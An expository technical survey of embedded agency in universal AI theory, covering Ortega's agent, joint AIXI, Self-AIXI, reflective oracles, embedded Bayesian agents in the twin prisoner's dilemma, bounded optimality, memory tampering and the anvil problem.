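Here $w(p)$ is its prior weight, and $\nu_p$ is the probability it assigned to each observation. The formula omits the probabilities it assigned to the agent's actions because Ortega treats those actions as interventions, which provide no evidence.

Suppose the robot has two equally likely hypotheses that make the same predictions about the warehouse. Under one, the robot turns left 90% of the time, and under the other it turns left 10% of the time. The robot picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its weight, and does what that hypothesis predicts. At first it is equally likely to turn left or right. If it turned left and counted this as evidence, the odds would move to 9 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, and the chance of another left turn would rise to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$. The robot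 would develop a habit from a random choice, without learning anything about the warehouse. Under Ortega's rule, the chance stays at 50%.

Ortega's agent never compares the values of its actions, so it doesn't need values for the ones it won't take. It treats rewards as ordinary observations. It succeeds by imitating the action that the world would have produced in its place. For example, a supervisor might steer a robot at some junctions and let it steer itself at others, with a possibly biased coin toss deciding each time. The robot must choose how it would act before it learns the result of the toss.

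For this kind of arrangement, Ortega proves a limit on how far the robot's choices can depart from the supervisor's over the robot's lifetime. If the coin is fair, the expected total divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) is at most $-\ln w(\mu)$, where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world. For example, if a 100-bit program with weight $2^{-100}$ generates everything the robot sees, and the supervisor's choices follow a fixed rule, the robot makes at most about 69 mistakes on average. If the robot acts at 90% of the junctions, the limit is nine times as high because the robot sees fewer demonstrations.

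The proof depends on the coin toss. If the robot could tell when the supervisor was about to stop steering, what it had learned while watching might not carry over to acting. Few teachers hand over control by tossing a coin, which limits where the result applies. The proof also guarantees only that the robot will match the supervisor, so if the supervisor prefers the worse corridor, the robot will learn to take it too.

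### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter studied an agent, which they call joint AIXI, that does learn from its own actions. It applies a universal distribution, $\xi_U$, to the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ of actions and percepts instead of to the percepts alone, as if the same rules produced both. This is the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world. Researchers usually assumed it would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail before them.

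To predict the result of an action $a$ after history $h$, joint AIXI gives each hypothesis $\nu_i$ the weight

$$\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a)}{\xi_U(h\,a)}$$

Hypotheses therefore get more weight in the agent's predictions if they gave a high probability to its past actions and to the action it is considering. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a form of evidential decision theory. Joint AIXI then plans ahead with these predictions, as AIXI does with its own.

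Like AIXI, joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so there is no guarantee that any of them generates its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and ask whether the agent would still learn to predict the percepts.

They use a very simple environment. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, there is no observation, and the reward is a copy of the action. A history might begin 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, with each action followed by an equal reward. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, had already studied sequences like this, in which each digit in an even position repeats the one before it. They remark that any child would soon see the pattern, but they showed that for some uncomputable choices of the digits in odd positions, the universal distribution's probability for the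 correct digit in even positions doesn't converge to 1.

Wyeth and Hutter infer that there is a sequence of actions on which joint AIXI's probability for the whole series of rewards falls to zero. This can happen even if it gives each reward a high probability. For example, a predictor that gave each correct reward a probability of 0.9 would give 100 of them in a row a probability of less than 1 in 30,000. The probability from AIXI's own mixture never falls below some fixed positive number, because one of its hypotheses is that the reward copies the action, and the actions can't be evidence against that hypothesis.

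The trouble arises because, under the universal distribution, the probabilities that the next digit is 0 or 1 add up to less than 1. The rest is the probability that the sequence ends, since some programs print a few digits and then stop or run forever without printing more. One can normalise the distribution by dividing both probabilities by their sum, so that 0.7 for the correct digit and 0.01 for the wrong one become about 0.986 and 0.014.

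Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised distribution learns every computable pattern of this kind, whatever the other digits are. They consider the programs that reproduce the sequence so far and then break the pattern. A machine with the pattern built in can stop each of these programs at the break, which turns it into a program that prints one finite string and halts. As the sequence gets longer, the share of such programs in the total weight of the programs that print its beginning approaches zero. So even on the bad sequences, the unnormalised predictor doesn't come to assign a high probability to the wrong digit. It assigns the probability missing from the correct digit to the sequence ending.

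Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictions, when it uses the normalised distribution, converge to the truth in every deterministic computable environment, for any sequence of actions. They doubt that anything similar holds for stochastic environments, but they don't know. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that spoil its unnormalised predictions, since the proof that such actions exist assumes an adversary picks them. Even accurate predictions about the actions it takes don't guarantee that it chooses good ones. Joint AIXI may behave well in all reasonable environments, but no one has shown this.

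Chance is less of an obstacle for a predictor with a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that such a predictor learns partial rules with probabilities, such as "the reward is 1 on 70% of trips". She compares the predictor with a hypothesis that uses the rule for the rewards and the predictor's own probabilities for everything else. Both assign the same probabilities to the actions, so any difference in their log loss comes from the rewards. The hypothesis is also in the predictor's class, so its total log loss can be lower than the predictor's by at most a fixed amount. This argument doesn't work for the ordinary universal distribution, because no hypothesis in its class can in general compute the distribution's own probabilities.

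Wyeth and Hutter also suggest a different mixture that avoids the failure. It keeps the joint hypotheses but updates their weights based only on how well they predicted the percepts, much as Ortega does. They prove that it assigns any series of percepts at least as high a probability as AIXI's mixture does, up to a constant factor. It therefore learns the copying environment whatever the agent does.

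### An agent that predicts its own policy

An agent may predict its own actions to help it plan. MuZero, for instance, searches more easily because it has learned to predict its own moves. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) takes this to the extreme with an agent called Self-AIXI, which predicts its future actions instead of searching through them.

Self-AIXI has one mixture of hypotheses about the environment, $\xi$, and another about its own policy, $\zeta$. It picks

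$$\arg\max_{a} Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ now and afterwards behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. Its present action is therefore a free input, and its later actions are predictions. Each time it acts, it updates $\zeta$ on what it did. If its choice was better than $\zeta$ had predicted, $\zeta$ now predicts better behaviour, and the next choice can build on that.

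This process can get stuck. Suppose that on every trip the robot can deliver a box nearby for a reward of 6 or carry it to a back room with two doors. One door leads to a reward of 10 and the other to nothing. The robot knows which door is which, but its self-model predicts that it will choose each with a probability of one half. It therefore values the back room at 5 and delivers nearby. AIXI would value the back room at 10, because it assumes that it will choose the better door. Self-AIXI would also choose that door if it got there, but it never goes, so its self-model never learns this.

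Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's if Self-AIXI's policy is among its own hypotheses and is "sensible off-policy". This second condition means roughly that the policy's shortfall from the best possible reward isn't much larger after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. They conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases. They also compared approximations of the two agents in five environments. The approximation of Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two.

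*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Jessica Taylor, fills one of the gaps by using reflective oracles to construct a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own. They leave the off-policy condition unresolved. They call it slightly unnatural and note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

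*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes that condition by making Self-AIXI act at random with a small probability $\tau$. A single random visit to the back room might be enough. The robot would choose the good door, and if its self-model follows Laplace's rule, the probability of that door would rise to 2/3. The back room would then be worth 6.7, and the robot would start going there on purpose. Kim and Lee prove that this version of Self-AIXI gets close to the best possible performance in every environment it considers possible. Some shortfall remains because the random actions never stop. On a scale from 0 to 1, their argument limits the eventual shortfall to about $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 0.2 if the agent explores on 1% of steps and 0.02 if it explores on 0.1%.

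Kim and Lee also describe an agent, AIQI, that has no model of its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action if it keeps following its current policy, and usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. They prove a similar guarantee for it. AIQI still involves self-reference, because its future rewards depend on its own policy, and its hypotheses must include the true effect of that policy.

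Self-AIXI is evidential if it updates its self-model on the action it is considering, and causal otherwise. Wyeth and his co-authors point out that one formula in the original paper omits this update, probably by mistake, which would make Self-AIXI use one-step causal decision theory. Suppose a robot is 90% sure that it always recharges on time and 10% sure that it never does. Skipping a recharge today gains 1, and never recharging loses 20 in the long run. If the robot leaves its self-model unchanged, it expects to lose $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ later whatever it does today, so it skips. If it updates on the action, skipping today implies that it never recharges. Skipping then has a value of $1 - 20 = -19$ and recharging has a value of 0, so it recharges.

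In both versions, the action gives the agent no evidence about the environment, because Self-AIXI's beliefs about the environment are independent of its beliefs about itself. Meulemans and colleagues drop this separation. Their agent also plans one step ahead, or a fixed number of steps in a more general version, but it has a single set of hypotheses about the whole universe, itself included. When it considers an action, it can therefore update its beliefs about the environment as well as its own future behaviour. For example, a robot of this kind about to enter a narrow aisle could take its own choice as evidence of what another robot with the same program is doing at the far end.

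## Agents that model one another

A robot about to enter a narrow aisle could predict the robot at the far end by running an exact copy of its program. If both robots do this, the copy begins by simulating the first robot, which simulates the second, and so on. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is an infinite loop, so neither robot ever moves. The robots could stop after three levels of simulation, but the innermost simulated robot would then act without a prediction, unlike the real one, and the error could spread to every level above it.

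The same difficulty arises with the robots' sizes, because if each robot holds an exact model of an environment that contains the other, each must be larger than the other. The assumption that an agent is larger than its environment is consistent, though often false, for a single agent, but it is contradictory for two agents that model each other.

Game theory's standard way around this is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. If two rock-paper-scissors players could each predict the other better than chance, both would have to win, which is a paradox. If each plays every move with probability 1/3, there is no pattern to exploit and the paradox disappears. Demski and Garrabrant object that game theory still splits the world into agents and everything else, which they consider almost as bad as dualism. The Nash equilibrium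 also assumes that the players have a correct picture of each other from the start, without an account of how they could learn it.

AIXI learns, but when two AIXIs interact, neither has the other among its hypotheses. As Meulemans and colleagues note, nothing then guarantees that they will learn to predict each other or approach a Nash equilibrium. Adding AIXI to the hypotheses wouldn't solve the problem, because the resulting agent would be even harder to compute and would again be missing from its own hypotheses.

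### The grain of truth

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a condition under which players can learn about each other. They studied players who repeat a game, see every move and know their own payoffs. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays the best response to its current beliefs. The prior contains a grain of truth if it gives some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This is realizability for games. If $\mu(h)$ is the true probability of a history $h$ and $\xi(h)$ is the player's probability for it, there must be a constant $C > 0$ such that

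$$\xi(h) \ge C\,\mu(h)$$

for every history. A player who gives the truth a prior of 0.01 can use $C = 0.01$. Kalai and Lehrer proved that when every player has a grain of truth, their predictions converge to the true probabilities, and their play approaches that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy.

Giving every player a grain of truth is hard. Suppose the two robots meet in the aisle every day, and each does best by doing the opposite of the other. Each assumes that the other enters with some fixed probability and estimates it with Laplace's rule. A robot waits if its estimate is above 1/2 and otherwise enters. On the first day both estimates are 1/2, so both robots enter and get stuck. The estimates rise to 2/3, so on the second day both wait. The estimates then return to 1/2, and both enter again. The robots alternate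 forever and never pass each other. Their estimates converge to 1/2, although each robot's behaviour is completely regular.

The designer could add the hypothesis that the other robot alternates between entering and waiting, starting with entering. Each robot would then consider the other slightly more likely than not to enter on the first day, so both would wait, immediately contradicting the new hypothesis. After a few days they would settle into another regular pattern that their hypotheses don't include.

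Meulemans and colleagues describe this circle in general terms. Player 1's best response depends on its hypotheses about player 2. If the designer adds that response to player 2's hypotheses, player 2's best response may change, and the designer may then have to add the new response to player 1's hypotheses. The players need a class of hypotheses that already contains the best responses computed from it. A class of a few simple strategies can have this property by luck, but it is much harder to construct a class that has it and contains every computable strategy.

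### Reflective oracles

One solution uses an oracle, an imaginary device that Demski and Garrabrant compare to a book of answers, which can answer questions no program can answer in general. An ordinary oracle can answer questions about programs, such as whether they will ever stop, but not every question about machines that use the oracle. Those questions need a stronger oracle, and questions about machines that use the stronger oracle need a stronger one still. An agent with the stronger oracle could predict one with the weaker oracle but not the other way round, so ordinary oracles don't help two equally powerful agents predict each other.

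In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that use the very same oracle. A question names a machine $M$, an input and a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and asks:

> Is the probability that $M$ outputs 1 on this input greater than $p$?

An oracle that always gave a definite yes or no would run into a contradiction. The following machine, adapted from an example in the work of Meulemans and colleagues, shows why:

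1. The machine gets its own description, as a quine does, and asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2.
2. If the answer is yes, it outputs 0. If the answer is no, it outputs 1.
3. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, because the machine would then never output 1.
4. An oracle that always answered no would also be wrong, because the machine would then always output 1.

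A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$. Suppose it answers yes with probability $t$. The machine then outputs 1 with probability $1 - t$. If $1 - t$ were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes, making $1 - t$ zero. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no, making $1 - t$ one. The only consistent value is therefore $t = 1/2$.

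The machine still does the opposite of every answer, but the question is about a probability, and the rules allow either answer when that probability is exactly 1/2. The mapmaker whose map the road crew wants to prove wrong doesn't have this option, because a map shows where the road will actually go rather than a probability.

Suppose each robot in the aisle asks the oracle whether the other will enter with probability greater than 1/2, and waits if the answer is yes. If they run the same program, each is asking about its own program and doing the opposite of what the oracle answers, like the machine above. Each therefore enters with probability 1/2. The oracle's random answers are independent, so on half of all days exactly one robot enters and they get past each other. This is a Nash equilibrium, and neither robot had to simulate the other.

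An agent can also use the oracle to measure a probability. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then asks about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. After ten questions it knows the probability to within about a thousandth. If a machine might run forever without outputting anything, the oracle has some freedom in the probability it assigns. For example, if a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat its probability of outputting 1 as any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5.

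Fallenstein and her co-authors proved that reflective oracles exist. A version of AIXI called reflective AIXI can then have as its hypotheses all the environments that a machine with such an oracle can produce. Reflective AIXI can itself run on such a machine, so its hypotheses include environments that contain other reflective AIXIs, and each player has a grain of truth about the others.

Proving that an oracle exists doesn't necessarily provide a way to approximate one. In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can keep revising its guesses at such an oracle's answers until they settle. According to Wyeth and Hutter, this means that reflective AIXI has a "stochastic anytime algorithm", a randomised program that can be interrupted at any point to get its best answer so far. Nobody has shown that AIXI itself has such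 an algorithm without allowing for a margin of error.

Agents built on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power and know everything that follows from their beliefs, which Demski and Garrabrant count as a major limitation. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main limitation of reflective AIXI, and a serious one. They add that it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. With the oracle, neither agent has to be larger than the other, but only because both consult something more powerful than any real computer.

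### Hypotheses about whole universes

Reflective AIXI can model other agents like itself, but it still treats its own action as a free input. In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues proposed embedded Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses describe entire universes, including the agent itself. A universe $\lambda$ gives the probability $\lambda(a \mid h)$ that the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, and the probability $\lambda(e \mid h a)$ that percept $e$ follows. The agent's predictions, $\rho$, are averages over these universes, weighted by how probable it considers each one.

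When the agent acts, it updates the weight of each universe on the action:

$$w(\lambda \mid h a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

The agent updates the weights again in the same way when the percept arrives. To choose an action, it compares the rewards that $\rho$ predicts after each possible action. This makes the agent evidential, since an action can count as good either because it causes a reward or because it is evidence that the agent lives in a universe with high rewards.

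Suppose an agent and another player can each cooperate or defect, and the agent starts with these probabilities for four universes:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Before it acts, the agent thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Once it cooperates, only the top row is possible, and the probability that the other player cooperates rises to $0.4/0.5 = 80\%$. The two choices are not causally linked in any universe. The agent learns about the other player because it was unsure which universe it was in. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs coupled. With 0.25 in every cell, the beliefs would be decoupled, and the agent would learn nothing about the other player from its own choice.

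They measure the coupling in a universe by comparing its prior with the product of the separate priors for the agent's policy $\pi$ and the environment $\nu$:

$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

This is $\log_2(0.4/0.25)$, or about 0.68 bits, for the universe in which both cooperate, and about −1.3 bits for the universe in which only the agent cooperates.

Coupled beliefs make sense if agents tend to resemble each other. Two AI agents may come from the same base model, as two animals may share genes, or they may have independently found the same solution to similar tasks. A preference for simple hypotheses also couples an agent's beliefs. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000 bits for the agents alone, while one with two copies of the same program takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and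 colleagues prove that the Solomonoff prior is always coupled, whichever universal machine defines it.

Coupling can also improve predictions. On average over the agent's own prior, coupled beliefs never give a greater prediction loss than decoupled beliefs built from the same separate priors. They can give a greater loss in a particular universe, for example if the other player is quite different from the agent.

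### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In the twin version, each player knows that the other is an exact copy of itself.

Let $q$ be the probability that the other player acts as the agent does. The evidential values of the two actions are

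$$V(\text{cooperate}) = 3q + 0(1 - q) = 3q$$

$$V(\text{defect}) = 1q + 5(1 - q) = 5 - 4q$$

Cooperating is better when $3q > 5 - 4q$, so $q$ must exceed $5/7$, or about 71%. For an exact copy, $q$ is 1, and cooperating is worth 3 while defecting is worth 1. With the coupled beliefs in the table, $q$ is 0.8, and cooperating is still better, at 2.4 to 1.8. With decoupled beliefs and an even chance that the other player cooperates, $q$ is 0.5, and defecting is better, at 3 to 1.5. The threshold depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs Meulemans and colleagues use, which are 3, 2, 1 and 0, $q$ must exceed $3/4$.

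A causal decision theorist would defect even against an exact copy. If the copy cooperates with probability $p$ whatever the agent does, defecting has an expected payoff of $5p + (1 - p) = 1 + 4p$ and cooperating has an expected payoff of $3p$, so defecting is better by $1 + p$ for every $p$. On this view, an agent that cooperates because its choice is evidence that the copy will cooperate too is making a mistake, since the choice does not change what the copy does. Someone who leaves a kitten alone to avoid finding out that they have a parasite makes the same mistake.

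Meulemans and colleagues reply that this calculation changes the agent's policy while holding the other player's fixed, which is impossible for two copies of one deterministic program in the same situation. An agent that considers defecting should infer that it would then be in a different universe, where its twin also defects. They also defend evidential reasoning on practical grounds, because current predictive models in machine learning estimate what usually follows an action, and it isn't easy to make them predict the result of an intervention instead.

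The reply is strong for exact copies, since two evidential agents get 3 each and two causal agents get 1 each. For players that are only similar, its strength depends on whether the correlation is real. An agent that wrongly sets $q$ at 0.8 against a player that always defects gets 0 instead of 1 until it corrects its beliefs. The better result for pairs of evidential agents also doesn't settle the dispute, because a causal theorist can agree that it is good to be the kind of agent whose twin cooperates and still deny that cooperating is the rational choice once both programs are fixed.

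### Finding out that the other player is a copy

Earlier research on cooperation between similar agents often assumed that they could read each other's source code, or gave them a score for how similar they were. An embedded Bayesian agent can work out the similarity from experience. Meulemans and colleagues show this with two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Both care only about the present round, so fear of retaliation gives them no reason to cooperate. Each considers it possible that the other is a copy but doesn't know whether it is.

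Suppose each agent starts with a 10% belief that the other is a copy and a 90% belief that it is an unrelated player, equally likely to cooperate or defect in each round. At first $q = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, which is below $5/7$, so both defect. A copy always makes the same move and an unrelated player does so half the time, so every matching round doubles the odds that the other player is a copy. These odds rise from 1 to 9 at the start to 8 to 9 after three matching rounds, a probability of 47%. This raises $q$ to about 0.74, above $5/7$, so both agents cooperate in the fourth round. Their moves keep matching, so they cooperate from then on.

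With a different prior, the agents might never cooperate. If they think that many unrelated players always defect, a long run of matching defections is weak evidence that they are copies. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents eventually cooperate only if the probability they initially assign to being copies exceeds $m/(1 + m)$, where $m$ is the prior probability that an unrelated player would defect forever against a defector. If $m$ is 20%, this threshold is about 17%, so agents that start with a probability of 10% defect forever.

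### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting if the other's policy stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define new kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including what it believes its actions reveal about the others, and its predictions match what happens. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also use the same method to work out what would follow from an action that nobody takes. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but some subjective embedded equilibria produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium does.

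The agreed rule is necessary because an agent that always cooperates gives defection a probability of zero, so the usual formula for what follows defection yields 0/0. Meulemans and colleagues take a limit in which both players cooperate with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$, as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. However small $\varepsilon$ becomes, an agent that defects should be certain that the other defects too, so cooperating is the best response. This result depends on the choice of limit. If $\varepsilon$ were instead the probability that only this agent defects, defecting would appear to earn 5, and cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium.

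Their main theorem covers agents that repeat a game forever, see all the actions and know their own payoffs. It has three further conditions:

- each agent has a grain of truth, so its predictions give the actual universe, including its own policy, some fixed share of the probability;
- each agent has a "grain of uncertainty", so it gives a positive probability to every action after every history;
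- each agent computes exactly the best response to its beliefs.

For any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is then a time after which, with probability greater than $1 - \varepsilon$, the agents' play forms a subjective embedded equilibrium except for prediction errors of at most $\varepsilon$. If all the agents share a prior over universes, their behaviour also approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

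The grain of truth is harder to secure when the agent is part of its environment, because the agent's prior affects its policy, and its policy is part of the universe. A designer who changes the prior therefore also changes the truth that the prior has to include. Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to solve this problem, and also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about the agent's own predictions, which average over machines that can use the same oracle. Machines that run forever without output can distort predictions made with a reflective oracle, but they don't distort these. With this alternative, however, all the agents must share one prior, and they can plan only approximately and for a limited number of steps, although this number can grow over time.

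The convergence result guarantees much less once agents can't see everything or don't know how rewards arise. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any change in its behaviour would lead to disaster, so it never makes a change and never finds out that it is wrong. The same is true of the subjective version of Nash equilibrium for agents outside their environment.

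In this wider setting, an agent doesn't need to be embedded to cooperate with its twin. A decoupled agent can entertain the hypothesis that the environment copies its action, and matching moves will support this as strongly as they support the hypothesis that the other player is a copy of the agent. It then cooperates because it falsely believes that its choice causes the other player's choice. However, there is less reason to give a high prior to an environment that copies actions, whereas a preference for simple universes favours copies of the agent.

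Limited planning can also prevent convergence to a best response. Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI's off-policy condition fails only in exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this for agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead with a Solomonoff prior. For a suitably chosen universal machine, such an agent can fail to approach its best response in a computable environment, even when it has a grain of truth.

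### Foundation models as joint predictors

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data, such as the language models that run many current AI agents. When such a model acts as an agent, its history is a sequence of its own actions and the responses to them, and it can predict both. Meulemans and colleagues therefore present their embedded Bayesian agents as an idealised version of these systems. The case for coupled beliefs also seems to apply to them, because many agents that meet may run on the same base model.

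Developers currently use the pretrained model differently, usually as a starting point for a policy that they then improve with model-free reinforcement learning. Meulemans and colleagues object that this trains an agent to do more of what worked in the past, which may stop working when other agents are learning too. They want agents to use the model to predict how the others will change, and to plan accordingly.

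Their theorems don't establish that a trained network would behave like an embedded Bayesian agent. The proofs give the agents oracles or assume a grain of truth, and the agents compute best responses that no real system could compute in general. A network has no explicit prior over universes, so a developer can't check that prior for a grain of truth or see how strongly it links the network's choices to those of a copy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a difference in that link alone determined whether two identical agents cooperated from the fourth round or defected forever.

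## When the environment can change or destroy the agent

Predicting another agent takes time and power, and the warehouse robot has a limited supply of both. Suppose its battery holds 100 units of charge, a delivery to the far end of the warehouse uses 95, and planning uses one unit per second. If the robot plans for six seconds and decides on the far delivery, it has only 94 units left, which is too few to complete it. The plan was right for the robot's state when it started planning, but planning changed that state by using up charge.

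The robot could instead plan for the state it will be in when it finishes planning. If it sets aside six seconds to plan, it assumes a charge of 94 and rejects the far delivery, but deciding how long to plan also uses charge.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, describe a way out of this regress that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 1995 under the name bounded optimality. The designer compares whole programs, so no program has to work out how long to plan. Each program runs on the given hardware $M$ for a fixed slice of real time per step, such as 0.01 seconds. If it hasn't produced an action by then, the hardware carries out a default action, and the program continues its calculation in the next slice. The best program is

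$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi^M} \sum_{q} p(q)\, u(h(\pi, q))$$

where $\Pi^M$ contains the programs that fit the hardware, $p(q)$ is the probability of environment $q$, and $u$ is the value of the history $h$ that results when $\pi$ runs in $q$. Suppose a forklift will block the short corridor in two seconds. A careful program that needs three seconds to choose the short corridor finds it blocked and gets at most 8.1. A crude program that always takes the short corridor gets 10, so it is the better program in this environment.

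Bounded optimality accounts for the time a program's calculations take, but not for their side effects. Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, gives an example in which side effects matter. Two machines, Rob and Omega, get 2 points each if both cooperate. Rob can exploit a cooperating Omega and get 3, which leaves Omega with nothing, but only after a long calculation that heats Rob's processor. If Omega defects, both get 1. Omega can measure Rob's temperature and defects whenever Rob heats up, so Rob does best to cooperate without calculating. AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable agent, can't do this, because it has to run a huge number of programs before every action.

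### Altered memories and altered programs

A leaking pipe could also change what the robot remembers. The robot might notice this by checking its records against its program. If the records show a left turn at a junction where the program would certainly have turned right, something has altered one or the other. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* summarises related work in which Orseau and Ring concluded that an agent can't in general be certain whether its memory has changed. They also constructed a memory-modifying environment in which every deterministic agent always gets a reward of 0, while an agent that picks at random among four actions gets 1/4 on average. Randomness helps because an environment that can restore an agent's memory to an earlier state can make a deterministic agent repeat itself, which makes its next action predictable.

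*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* considers it more realistic to assume that an agent has a small amount of secure memory, which the environment can neither read nor change, and a larger amount of ordinary memory. The agent keeps a secret key in the secure memory and uses it to compute a short code for each ordinary record. Anything that alters a record without the key is very unlikely to produce the matching code, so the agent can detect damage, though not undo it. The secure memory is a small version of the private work tape in Hutter's model. In a physical robot, a falling box could damage either one.

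The environment can also respond to the agent's program. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. For example, a manager might refuse to reward any robot that runs version 4.2 of its software. So when the environment can read the agent's code, no agent can match every other agent in every environment, even in the long run.

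*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proves that an agent able to rewrite its own program will never do so if it is outside its environment, has enough computing power to find the best action, and changes its program only for a strict gain. Such an agent judges a new program by its present utility function, the rule that assigns values to histories. A new program could do better after some future history only by choosing a better action there, but the present program already chooses the best one, so no change can produce a strict gain.

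The warehouse robot has limited computing power, so a faster planner could help it a great deal. It can't simulate the faster planner to find out how much, because the simulation would take too long. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the agent learn a model of itself from its history, including how well it has done with different resources, and use this model to estimate the value of an improvement.

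### The anvil problem

AIXI has no such model of itself. *Anvil Problem* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, with the best-known statement of the difficulty. He predicted that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its head "just to see what happens". In his view, AIXI can't represent the possibility that an outside event could change its computations.

AIXI's formula covers every computable way its future percepts could arise, but only one way its future actions could arise, with AIXI picking the best one each time. The formula has no term for a future in which a cracked processor determines its actions.

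Soares argues that this would make AIXI*tl* fail even at tasks without accidents. In one of his games, Rob carries cargo worth 1 dollar and Omega carries cargo worth 100 dollars. Omega will trade only if the first eight memory registers of Rob's computer contain a simple program that is certain to complete the trade. Omega can't simulate a program as large as AIXI*tl*, so it requires one that it can check quickly. If AIXI*tl* runs on Rob's computer, it controls only the register that holds Rob's next action. It can't rewrite the others, so it never gets Omega's cargo, however often it plays.

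One objection is that people can't rewrite their brains either. Another is that the fault lies in the wiring, since an engineer could connect AIXI*tl*'s output to the registers that hold its program. Soares replies that the result would no longer be AIXI*tl* after its first step, so the proofs about AIXI*tl* wouldn't apply to it. The machine might even replace its program with one that has no model of the environment. This doesn't show that the rewired machine would do badly.

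### Learning to avoid damage

*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue about these arguments, discusses a reply in which Hutter suggests that a person could watch AIXI and press a button to reward it for doing the right thing. If the person lowers the reward as AIXI starts to lift the anvil, AIXI learns to put the anvil down. AIXI doesn't need to experience every danger, because it considers shorter programs more probable, and a program in which all damage to the body lowers the reward is shorter than one that makes an exception for anvils. If the exception takes 20 bits to describe, the second program is about a million times less probable.

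Dangers that give no warning are a problem for any agent that has to learn about the world from nothing. In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, an AIXI specialist adds that people understand death no more deeply than AIXI does.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI may even have a way to represent death already. Like the universal distribution, its hypotheses can give the possible next percepts probabilities that add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. If hypothesis $\nu$ assigns the probability $\nu(e \mid ha)$ to percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$, the chance of death is

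$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha)$$

For example, if the only possible percepts have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the remaining 0.1 is the probability that the agent gets no percept and dies. It can't act again without a percept, because its policy chooses each action in response to a history that ends with one.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent treats this kind of death exactly like a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0. The expected reward is a sum over the percepts that might arrive, and a percept that never arrives adds nothing. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, an agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid an action that is certain to kill it, without needing an explicit concept of death.

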